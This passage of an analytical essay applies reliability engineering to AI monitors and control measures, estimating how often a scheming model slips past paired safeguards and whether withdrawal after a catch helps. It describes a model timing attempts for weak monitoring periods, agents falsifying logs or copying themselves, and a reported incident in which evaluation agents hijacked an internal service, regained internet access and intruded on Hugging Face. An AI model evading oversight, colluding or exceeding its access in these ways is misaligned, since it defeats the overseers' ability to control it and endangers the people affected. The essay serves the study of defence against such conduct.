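The target is one catastrophe per 10,000 years, which the service meets only if β is no more than about 11.7%. It therefore just meets the target at 10% and misses it at 20%. In the earlier case, where 1% of attempts were hard for both safeguards, the joint miss rate was the same as for a β of about 25%.

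With β at 10%, adding a third safeguard would reduce the joint miss rate only from 1.08 to 1.00 in 1,000, because this model assumes that every common cause defeats all three. Rausand and Lundteigen point out this limitation and describe an alternative, the PDS method, which adjusts β for the number of components and how many must work. Where any one of three components is enough, the method halves β, so the third safeguard would cut the joint miss rate to about 0.5 in 1,000. If two of the three have to work, it doubles β.

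They also criticise how the model splits a fixed total. If an engineer lowers β by removing some common causes, the formula raises the rate of independent failures, which makes no physical sense. In the running example, lowering β from 20% to 10% raises each safeguard's independent misses from 8 to 9 in 1,000. The C-factor model, a variant, avoids this by holding the independent rate fixed and adding the common failures to it.

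Despite these faults, the beta-factor model is far more realistic than assuming independence. Another of Rausand and Lundteigen's exercises concerns a shutdown system with six sensors, a logic unit and two valves. Its calculated PFD is 5 in 100,000 without common causes and 96 in 100,000 with them, about nineteen times as high. Almost all of the increase comes from causes that disable both valves.

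Engineers usually take β from a checklist or maintenance records. The checklist in the guidelines to IEC 61508 gives points for measures such as physical separation, different designs, staff training and protection from the environment, and converts the score into a β between 0.5% and 10% for a pair of components. An operator with good records can instead calculate the share of a component's failures whose cause also disabled its partner.

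Neither source helps much with AI. The checklist is meant for hardware, and an AI operator is unlikely to have records of real attempts that got past two safeguards. Experiments with ordinary software suggest that the hardware values would be too low. Littlewood and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment in which professional programmers built a program and a backup to commercial standards, and the combination prevented about 70% of the failures the main program would have had alone. If the second AI safeguard stopped only 70% of what the first one missed, both would miss 3 attempts in 1,000, and F would be 2.4 times the target. In the experiments on AI-generated code, using several versions also brought less than half the gain that independence would have allowed.

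### The coincident-failure ratio

Because nobody can look up a β for AI safeguards, the operator has to measure the overlap. In July 2026 Ghanem proposed a *coincident-failure ratio*, written ρ, for a system that produces work and another that checks it:

ρ = rate at which flawed work gets past the checker ÷ (rate of flawed work × checker's miss rate)

A ratio of 1 means that the two fail independently, a higher one means that they tend to fail together, and a lower one is Littlewood and Miller's better-than-independent case. The checker's miss rate has to come from flaws that the producer had no part in, or the overlap would be on both sides of the division and cancel out. To measure the ratio, a tester would:

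1. collect cases with known flaws, some made by the producer and some planted independently, along with flawless cases for comparison;
2. measure how often the producer's own output is flawed;
3. measure how often the checker misses the planted flaws;
4. measure how often the producer's output is flawed and still passes the check;
5. divide the result of step 4 by the product of steps 2 and 3.

Suppose 10% of an agent's programs contain a security flaw, the monitor misses 5% of planted flaws, and 1.5% of all the programs are flawed and pass the monitor (all invented figures). The ratio is 1.5% ÷ (10% × 5%) = 3, so the monitor misses 15% of the agent's own flaws, three times its miss rate on planted ones.

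For catastrophic attempts, the ratio shows how far a value of m measured on staged attempts falls below the true value. If the agent's own attempts were three times as likely as the testers' to get past the safeguard, F would be three times as high as calculated. But measuring the ratio would require many attempts by the agent itself. If the agent made an attempt at 1 in 10,000 opportunities, 30,000 trials would produce only about three attempts.

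The calculation is easier for two safeguards, because testers can supply all the attempts. The ratio, ρ, is then the rate at which both miss, divided by the product of their miss rates. Ghanem leaves the organisation to decide what ratio is acceptable, but in the running example the limit follows from the target. The target allows the pair to miss 1 attempt in 800, which is 12.5 times the product, so ρ can be as high as 12.5. In 10,000 staged attempts, the first safeguard would miss about 100. The second would miss about one of those if the two were independent and about 12 if ρ were at its limit, a difference that is easy to detect. The operator could instead test the pair as a unit, which would take 2,400 staged attempts without a joint miss.

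Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each class of flaw, because a checker may be independent of a producer on memory errors but share its mistakes about access permissions. The test must also include the classes in the right proportions. In the earlier example with hard and easy attempts, the safeguards are independent within each group, so the ratio is 1 for each group but 25 for all attempts together. A tester who left out the hard 1% would measure a ratio of 1 and a joint miss rate of about 1 in 40,000, which is about a hundredth of the true rate.

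A measured ratio also goes out of date, so Ghanem would repeat the measurement whenever either system gets a new model, supplier or round of training. Ghanem would also keep the test cases secret and change them regularly so that nobody can tune a system to pass them. Ghanem reports no new experiment, but hypothesizes that AI systems of the same origin fail together across building, defending and testing software, and says that a ratio close to 1 for such systems would refute this.

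Human reviewers need the same scrutiny. People probably miss different attempts than a language model does, which is a good reason to include them. But a reviewer who reads the monitor's verdict first may defer to it and miss much of what the monitor missed. Ghanem predicts that the ratio would be lower if reviewers had to record their own judgement before seeing the monitor's. This is easy to arrange, and an operator could test the prediction with staged attempts.

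### Shared failure modes of alignment techniques

The agent's own restraint also depends on several techniques that can fail together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (October 2025), Leonard Dung and Florian Mai examine seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend. They list seven conditions in which techniques might fail:

- Safety costs more than developers are willing to pay.
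- AI capabilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Judging a piece of work is hardly easier than doing it.
- Models apply what they learned in safety training in dangerous ways elsewhere.

Three of the techniques train a model on feedback from people, from another AI system, or from a supervisor weaker than the model. These are also the easiest to add to current training methods. In Dung and Mai's table, all three are vulnerable to capability jumps, early pretence, broad misbehaviour, difficult evaluation and dangerous generalisation. The two that use AI systems as supervisors are also vulnerable to collusion. A developer who used all three would therefore have much less protection than three independent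 safeguards would provide.

Other pairs complement each other better. In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and in *representation engineering*, researchers find and adjust a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. In the table, debate is vulnerable to five of the conditions and representation engineering to two, and they share only dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai consider this a promising combination, provided that the two are compatible and debate works in practice. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation. The exception is *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't act. Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies might not use it.

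The table lists possible common causes of failure but not their probabilities. Two techniques may be vulnerable to the same condition without both failing when it arises, and a very unlikely condition matters less than a likely one. Some entries are also debatable. For iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for AI systems and trains a stronger system on the results, Dung and Mai rule out both pretence and collusion in the table but accept in the text that either might occur. They call the analysis exploratory and expect later evidence to change it.

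All seven techniques mainly affect the agent's behaviour, so their joint failure would raise a. An operator who wanted to keep a and m separate would also have to ask whether the condition that made the techniques fail together would defeat the monitor.

### Four layers and conditional probabilities

One way to multiply probabilities without assuming independence is to make each of them conditional on the failures before it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, do this for the survival of humanity over the next few thousand years. They describe four layers of protection, any one of which would be enough:

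1. Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
4. People can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have destructive goals.

The probability of destruction is the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. With a 90% chance of holding, it is 1 in 10,000, and with a 10% chance, it is about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues consider the 90% case unreasonably optimistic given the problems they find with each layer, and conclude that the risk is at least around 5%.

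Multiplying the conditional probabilities is always valid, because it follows from the definition of conditional probability, but estimating them is difficult. Someone might give oversight a 90% chance of working in general, but only 50% in a world where AI is already extremely powerful and has destructive goals. Using the 90% figure by mistake would put the chance of failure at 10% instead of 50%, making the risk look five times smaller. People usually have some sense of the unconditional figure, but nobody has observed a world in which the first three layers have failed.

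Small disagreements about the layers also multiply. The optimist in their example gives each layer nine times the pessimist's chance of holding, and ends up with a chance of destruction 6,561 times lower. (The paper applies that factor to the chance of survival by mistake; the two estimates of survival, about 100% and 34%, differ only by a factor of three.)

In the running example, the same method requires measuring how often the first safeguard misses an attempt and how often the second misses an attempt that got past the first. The service meets its target if the first rate is 1 in 100 and the second is at most 1 in 8. The operator can measure the second rate by having testers stage attempts until enough have got past the first safeguard, whereas Cappelen and colleagues have to estimate their conditional figure by judgment.

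### A bow-tie model of losing control

A preprint from June 2026 applies barrier failure rates to the whole field of AI. It uses a *bow-tie diagram*, which places an accident in the middle, the threats that could lead to it on the left, and its consequences on the right, with barriers along each path. The preprint estimates a 12.8% chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

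The model covers six threats, each with an initial probability and two or three barriers. For example, the threat of AI systems pretending to be safe has an initial probability of 20%. Its three barriers are training that makes a system accept correction (60% chance of failure), monitoring of the system's behaviour and internal workings (50%), and general alignment techniques (45%). Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 2.7%. The results for the six threats add up to 12.4%, and the simulated total is slightly higher because several of the input ranges extend further up than down.

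The model assumes that the barriers within each path fail independently. That is doubtful, because a system able to deceive its developers during training might well deceive its monitors too. If the failures in each path instead overlapped as much as possible, all the barriers would fail whenever the most reliable one did. Adding up the six paths on that assumption gives 38%, three times the published figure, with the same barrier failure rates. The preprint acknowledges that it may underestimate correlated failures, but its simulation doesn't include them.

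The interval is narrow because the simulation also assumes that its inputs are independent of one another. In each of 1,000 runs, it draws a separate value for each of the 23 inputs on the left side of the diagram from that input's range. Some inputs come out high and others low, so most of the variation cancels out. Alignment techniques appear on three of the paths, and the simulation draws their failure rate separately for each path, so the same techniques can be strong on one path and weak on another in the same run.

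If the experts who supplied the inputs were all overly optimistic or all overly pessimistic, their errors wouldn't cancel. In the preprint's sensitivity analysis, moving just the six initial probabilities to the bottom or top of their ranges changes the result to 8.2% or 17.9%, both well outside the 90% interval. If all 23 inputs rose and fell together, the interval would run from about 6% to 23%.

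Even that wider interval would cover only the ranges chosen for the inputs, some of which have little support. For many barriers, according to the preprint's appendix, no source gives a failure rate directly, and the figure is inferred from more general remarks. One of the reports it draws on gives expert estimates for loss of control that range from 10% to 80%. The simulation does not resolve that disagreement, because the experts differ about its inputs.

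## Allowing for detection, withdrawal and a system that picks its moment

In the shared-flaw case, a flawed model makes about eight attempts a year. In the calculations so far, it stays in service all year, even though the safeguard stops nearly every attempt. A real operator would probably withdraw the model the first time it caught an attempt, which changes the result considerably.

### When the first catch ends the deployment

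Let s be the probability that an attempt succeeds, and c the probability that the operator catches it and withdraws the model. The remaining attempts fail without anyone noticing, with probability 1 − s − c, and the model stays in service. For the first success to come at attempt k, all the earlier attempts must have failed unnoticed, so its probability is (1 − s − c)^(k − 1) × s. Adding this up over every k gives a geometric series, whose sum is

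P(eventual success) = s ÷ (s + c)

Neither N nor a appears in the result. If 1% of attempts succeed, the operator catches 50% and the other 49% fail unnoticed, the chance of eventual success is 0.01 ÷ 0.51, or about 2%, whether the model has a thousand opportunities left or a billion. The 49% is left out of the division because an unnoticed failure only delays the outcome.

In the running example, the safeguard misses 1 attempt in 100. If every miss is a catastrophe and every stopped attempt leads to withdrawal, then s is 0.01, c is 0.99, and the first attempt ends in either catastrophe or withdrawal. A flawed model that stays in service after stopped attempts has a 7.7% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year and a 55% chance within ten years. If it is withdrawn after the first stopped attempt, the chance is 1.0% over either period.

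### Why a shared flaw helps

All copies of a model have the same weights, so catching one attempting sabotage is evidence about every copy and gives the operator good reason to stop them all. An employer who catches one thief, by contrast, learns little about the other employees.

If there is a 1% chance that the model has the flaw, withdrawal cuts the chance of a catastrophe in the first year to 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000, which equals the target. In the all-or-nothing case, the chance falls to one in a million. But if attempts are independent mistakes that any available model would make at the same rate, a replacement is no safer, and F stays at eight times the target. Withdrawal is therefore far more effective when attempts share a cause, even though shared causes make safeguards that have to work together much less reliable.

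Frequent updates reduce this benefit, because each new version could be flawed and gets its own first attempt. With four versions a year, each with an independent 1% chance of the flaw, F is about 3.5 times the target even if the operator withdraws every version at its first caught attempt.

### What withdrawal requires

The calculation assumes that staff recognise what they have caught, that they stop every copy before it makes another attempt, and that the replacement lacks the flaw. If any of these assumptions is false, the danger remains and the catch should not count towards c. Suppose, for illustration, that only one catch in ten leads to the flaw's removal. Then c is 0.099, and the flawed model's chance of eventual success is 0.01 ÷ 0.109, or 9.2%. Its chance within the first year is 5.3%, not much lower than the 7.7% with no withdrawal at all.

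Quick withdrawal matters most when attempts come in quick succession. The all-or-nothing model makes about 15 attempts a week, so if staff take a week to stop it after the first catch, the chance that some attempt succeeds rises from 1% to about 15%. If 200 copies made attempts at the same moment, the chance would be 87%, and withdrawal would come too late to help.

The events before the Hugging Face intrusion show how a company can catch a model misbehaving and leave it running. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June 2026. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation using an internal software service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken over the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents'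 credentials and blocked the known weakness. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new message board and regained access to the internet. The intrusion followed within days.

The staff had repaired the service but kept the model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that one internal team had seen an agent use the message board in late May, but that the leaders handling the July alert did not understand its significance. The company did not quarantine the weights of the model mainly responsible or delay its most advanced training runs until after the intrusion. In August it slowed model development while it overhauled its research systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). These evaluations ran with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI believes its product safeguards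 would have flagged the behaviour.

Replacing the model mainly responsible might not have been enough either, because agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. They may have done so only because they could read the first model's messages, or because both models had learned similar habits in training. An operator needs to know which explanation is right before trusting a replacement. METR has urged companies to log such incidents and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

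A company may also decide to keep using a model it knows is dangerous. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* discusses shutting a model down once it has tried to escape, and describes this as a policy developers could plausibly adopt. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* covers the case where developers knowingly keep using such a model. For those developers, c is close to zero whatever the monitor detects, unless they respond to a catch in another effective way.

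### A system that waits for a weak moment

So far we have assumed that the flawed model's attempts come at random times. But a model could improve its chance of success by waiting until the safeguard was weak.

Suppose the safeguard misses 1 attempt in 200 during 99% of the year and 1 in 2 during the remaining 1%, perhaps because reviewers are overloaded or the monitor is running in a reduced mode (all invented figures). The average miss rate is still about 1 in 100. Eight of the year's 800 opportunities fall in the weak periods. The table assumes the first catch ends the deployment.

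| When the flawed model makes attempts | Share of attempts the safeguard misses | Chance of a catastrophe in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1% | 1.0% |
| At chosen moments, one in ten of them weak | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Only at weak moments | 50% | 50% |

With a 1% chance that the model is flawed, the last row gives a risk of 1 in 200 per year, fifty times the target, even though the service, the safeguard and its average miss rate have not changed. F = N × a × m still holds, but m is the miss rate averaged over the attempts that occur, and the model now makes all of them when the miss rate is 1 in 2. Withdrawal does little against such a model because its first attempt may succeed.

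The second row shows that a model doesn't need precise knowledge to benefit from waiting. An agent working inside a company could read maintenance notices, see how long approvals take, or find the monitor's settings in a file. Until it acts, its record is as clean as a safe model's. Staged attempts won't reveal the problem if testers run them only during office hours, and a model that can tell when it is being tested could avoid the tests altogether.

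If a model waits for the safeguard to weaken, the operator should first improve the safeguard at its weakest moments. Halving the misses in normal periods would cut the average miss rate by a quarter but leave the last row of the table unchanged. It would be much easier to suspend the agent's dangerous access whenever the safeguard is weak. The agent would lose eight opportunities a year, and the miss rate would never exceed 1 in 200 while it had access, so the risk would fall to half the target. But the operator would have to detect the weak periods as reliably as the model does.

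A second safeguard also helps if its weak periods fall at unrelated times. Both would then be weak together for less than an hour a year, and a model in service for three months would have only a 2% chance of encountering such a period. It would usually have to act when only one safeguard was weak, and the pair would then miss 1 attempt in 400. A common cause of the kind the beta-factor model counts, such as a power cut that disables both, would remove most of this benefit.

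Many services can sometimes be vulnerable at the same time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) that a war or natural disaster could make a grab for power more attractive to many AI systems at once, even if they never communicate. One system's attempt could also make others more inclined to try, because it might create the disorder they were waiting for, or because they expected to be worse off once people had dealt with it.

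### Random failures and deliberate ones

Some critics think that a deliberate adversary makes reliability engineering the wrong discipline for AI. Computers send many files with a *checksum*, a short number calculated from the contents, which the receiver recalculates to detect damage. A 32-bit checksum misses random damage about once in 4 billion cases, but someone who alters the file on purpose can calculate a matching checksum and escape detection every time. Redundant components that vote on a result, and backup disks, likewise depend on failures coinciding only by chance. On this view, a capable AI system with harmful aims would cause the simultaneous failures that the reliability calculation treats as nearly impossible, so alignment is closer to computer security than to reliability.

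Engineers who work on critical software reply that their field has never dealt only with random failures. Standards such as IEC 61508 also cover design faults. One common defence is a separate mechanism with a very narrow job. For example, a *watchdog* is a timer that restarts an unresponsive processor. Another defence is a simple external checker, like the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. Because the checker's job is narrow, engineers can make it more reliable than the system it checks, and design it so that its own failure does no harm while the main system works.

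The reply is right about design faults, but an adversary can search for the conditions that trigger them. If a guard fails on one input in a million and inputs arrive by chance, the fault will seldom matter. An adversary that finds the input, however, can use it at the first opportunity. The critics' objection has little force against honest mistakes, because they aren't aimed at gaps in the safeguards. An operator therefore needs two values of m. One is an average for mistakes, measured on representative cases. The other is a worst case for deliberate attempts, measured by testers who know how the safeguards work and can choose when to attack.

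### The "first critical try"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that humanity will get only one real chance with *superintelligence*, AI that far surpasses people. Yudkowsky used the phrase "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin* (2022), and set out the argument at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). It has roughly four steps:

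1. At some point there will be enough machine intelligence in the world to kill everyone if it turned against people.
2. If it does turn against them, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.
3. Every earlier experiment must therefore involve systems too weak to do this.
4. A system that can win differs from one that can't, partly because it can work out that it would win, so safe behaviour in the experiments may not carry over.

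Yudkowsky compares the last step to trusting someone with a billion dollars because they were honest with ten dollars. Even if the person hasn't changed, they can consider whether this is a good time to steal. A system that reasons this way makes no attempt while s is low, so the operator has nothing to catch. It makes its first attempt when s is high, and a success is catastrophic.

He also uses cases from engineering. In 1982 NASA sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further corrections and NASA lost it permanently. A mistake can disable the mechanism for correcting mistakes, and an operator could lose the power to withdraw a model in the same way. NASA lost contact with another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators'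 best guess was that fuel vapour had leaked and built up over eleven months in zero gravity, conditions that no test on Earth had reproduced.

Carlsmith accepts that there may be a first critical try but doubts that much follows from that alone. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because the water could be poisoned, but this is no cause for worry because it almost certainly isn't. People have also got some hard things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by first learning enough in similar situations with lower stakes. The question is whether they can do the same with AI.

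He also thinks people could avoid some critical tries by keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI system is ever able to take over, which he considers a goal worth working towards. Preventing a group of systems from gaining that ability is harder, because people would probably rely on some powerful AI systems to restrain others. If the systems don't coordinate, the outcome depends on timing. If a second system escapes six months after the first, people may have dealt with the first by then, but they may not have if the second escapes within days.

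### Whether smaller failures give warning

Other critics stress what people can learn before the critical try. In passages collected in the comments on *Irretrievability*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects experiments and trial and error to teach a great deal about alignment. Sam Marks suggests AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it. Early versions would then make attempts when s was perhaps 1%, and operators would catch nearly all of those attempts. The computer scientist Boaz Barak objects in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares dwell on nuclear and space accidents but not on the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned. He says experience with AI so far does not suggest a single threshold beyond which all is lost.

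That experience can't settle the matter, because a system waiting for the threshold would behave well before reaching it. But the same point makes Yudkowsky's claim hard to test. He replies to the critics that he never denied people can learn from weaker systems, only that they will learn enough. Several commenters concluded that the dispute is about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still hold for stronger ones. One of them thought the essay offered no way to estimate this. That seems right, because its historical cases show that careful people can learn a lot and still fail, but not how often they do.

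Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people would make good use of a warning. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a web page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they contrast AI failures with the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, they argue, its developers can't trace the cause, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare, which may well leave the flaw in place. They also expect any visible disaster to come from a fairly weak system, so people may draw the wrong lesson, for instance that the answer is a smarter model.

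OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion a "warning shot", and it provides some evidence for both sides. As the critics would expect, dangerous behaviour appeared in a system that fell well short of causing a catastrophe, and it led to costly changes. But the company had missed the significance of earlier signs, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. The incident provides less evidence about a system that picks its moment, because the agents were mostly trying to cheat on a test and left messages about it where investigators could read them.

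### Safety as a property of the whole system

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay recast his examples as problems of control, in which a process drifts off course faster than anyone can correct it. Viking 1 lost its only channel for corrections, and no sensor on the Mars Observer detected the drift. This is close to the approach of Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT, who treats safety as a property of a whole system of people, organisations and machines. A 2026 essay that shares the title of her book, *Engineering a Safer World*, applies her approach to loss of control over AI. The essay, by someone who modelled such risks for the British government, argues that a disaster never has a single root cause, because there are always processes that could have prevented the final event and didn't.

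In this view, anything that keeps a process safe is a controller, whether it is a thermostat, a company's management or a regulator. A controller needs to sense what is happening, understand it using a model, decide what to do and act. OpenAI's sensing worked on 27 June, when the alert arrived, but its understanding and deciding failed. A test of the monitor alone would not have revealed that failure.

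The value of c therefore depends on the whole organisation. Suppose that the monitor stops 99% of attempts, and that understanding, deciding and acting each work 90% of the time (invented figures again). Then c is 0.99 × 0.9³, or 0.72. The flawed model's chance of eventual success rises only from 1% to 1.4%, because staff who mishandle one catch will probably get another. The risk is much higher if they make the same mistake every time. If there is a 10% chance that they would explain away every catch, a flawed model has about an 11% chance of eventual success if it stays in service long enough.

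An AI agent can also act on its controllers, which the essay regards as the special difficulty of AI. It could falsify logs, copy itself to unmonitored machines, or influence the people who decide whether to withdraw it. Automating research has a similar effect, even without ill intent, because it leaves fewer people to notice or report a problem. Each of these lowers c before the agent makes its main attempt. Regulators may be too slow to compensate. Leveson notes that safety standards can take years to develop or change, while the invented service replaces its model every three months.

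The systems view doesn't give a number for F, and the essay says that choosing which parts of a system to examine is an art. But an operator can measure some of what the essay describes. The operator could stage an attempt without telling the staff, then record whether the alert reached someone with the authority to withdraw the model, what that person decided, and how long it took to stop the last copy.
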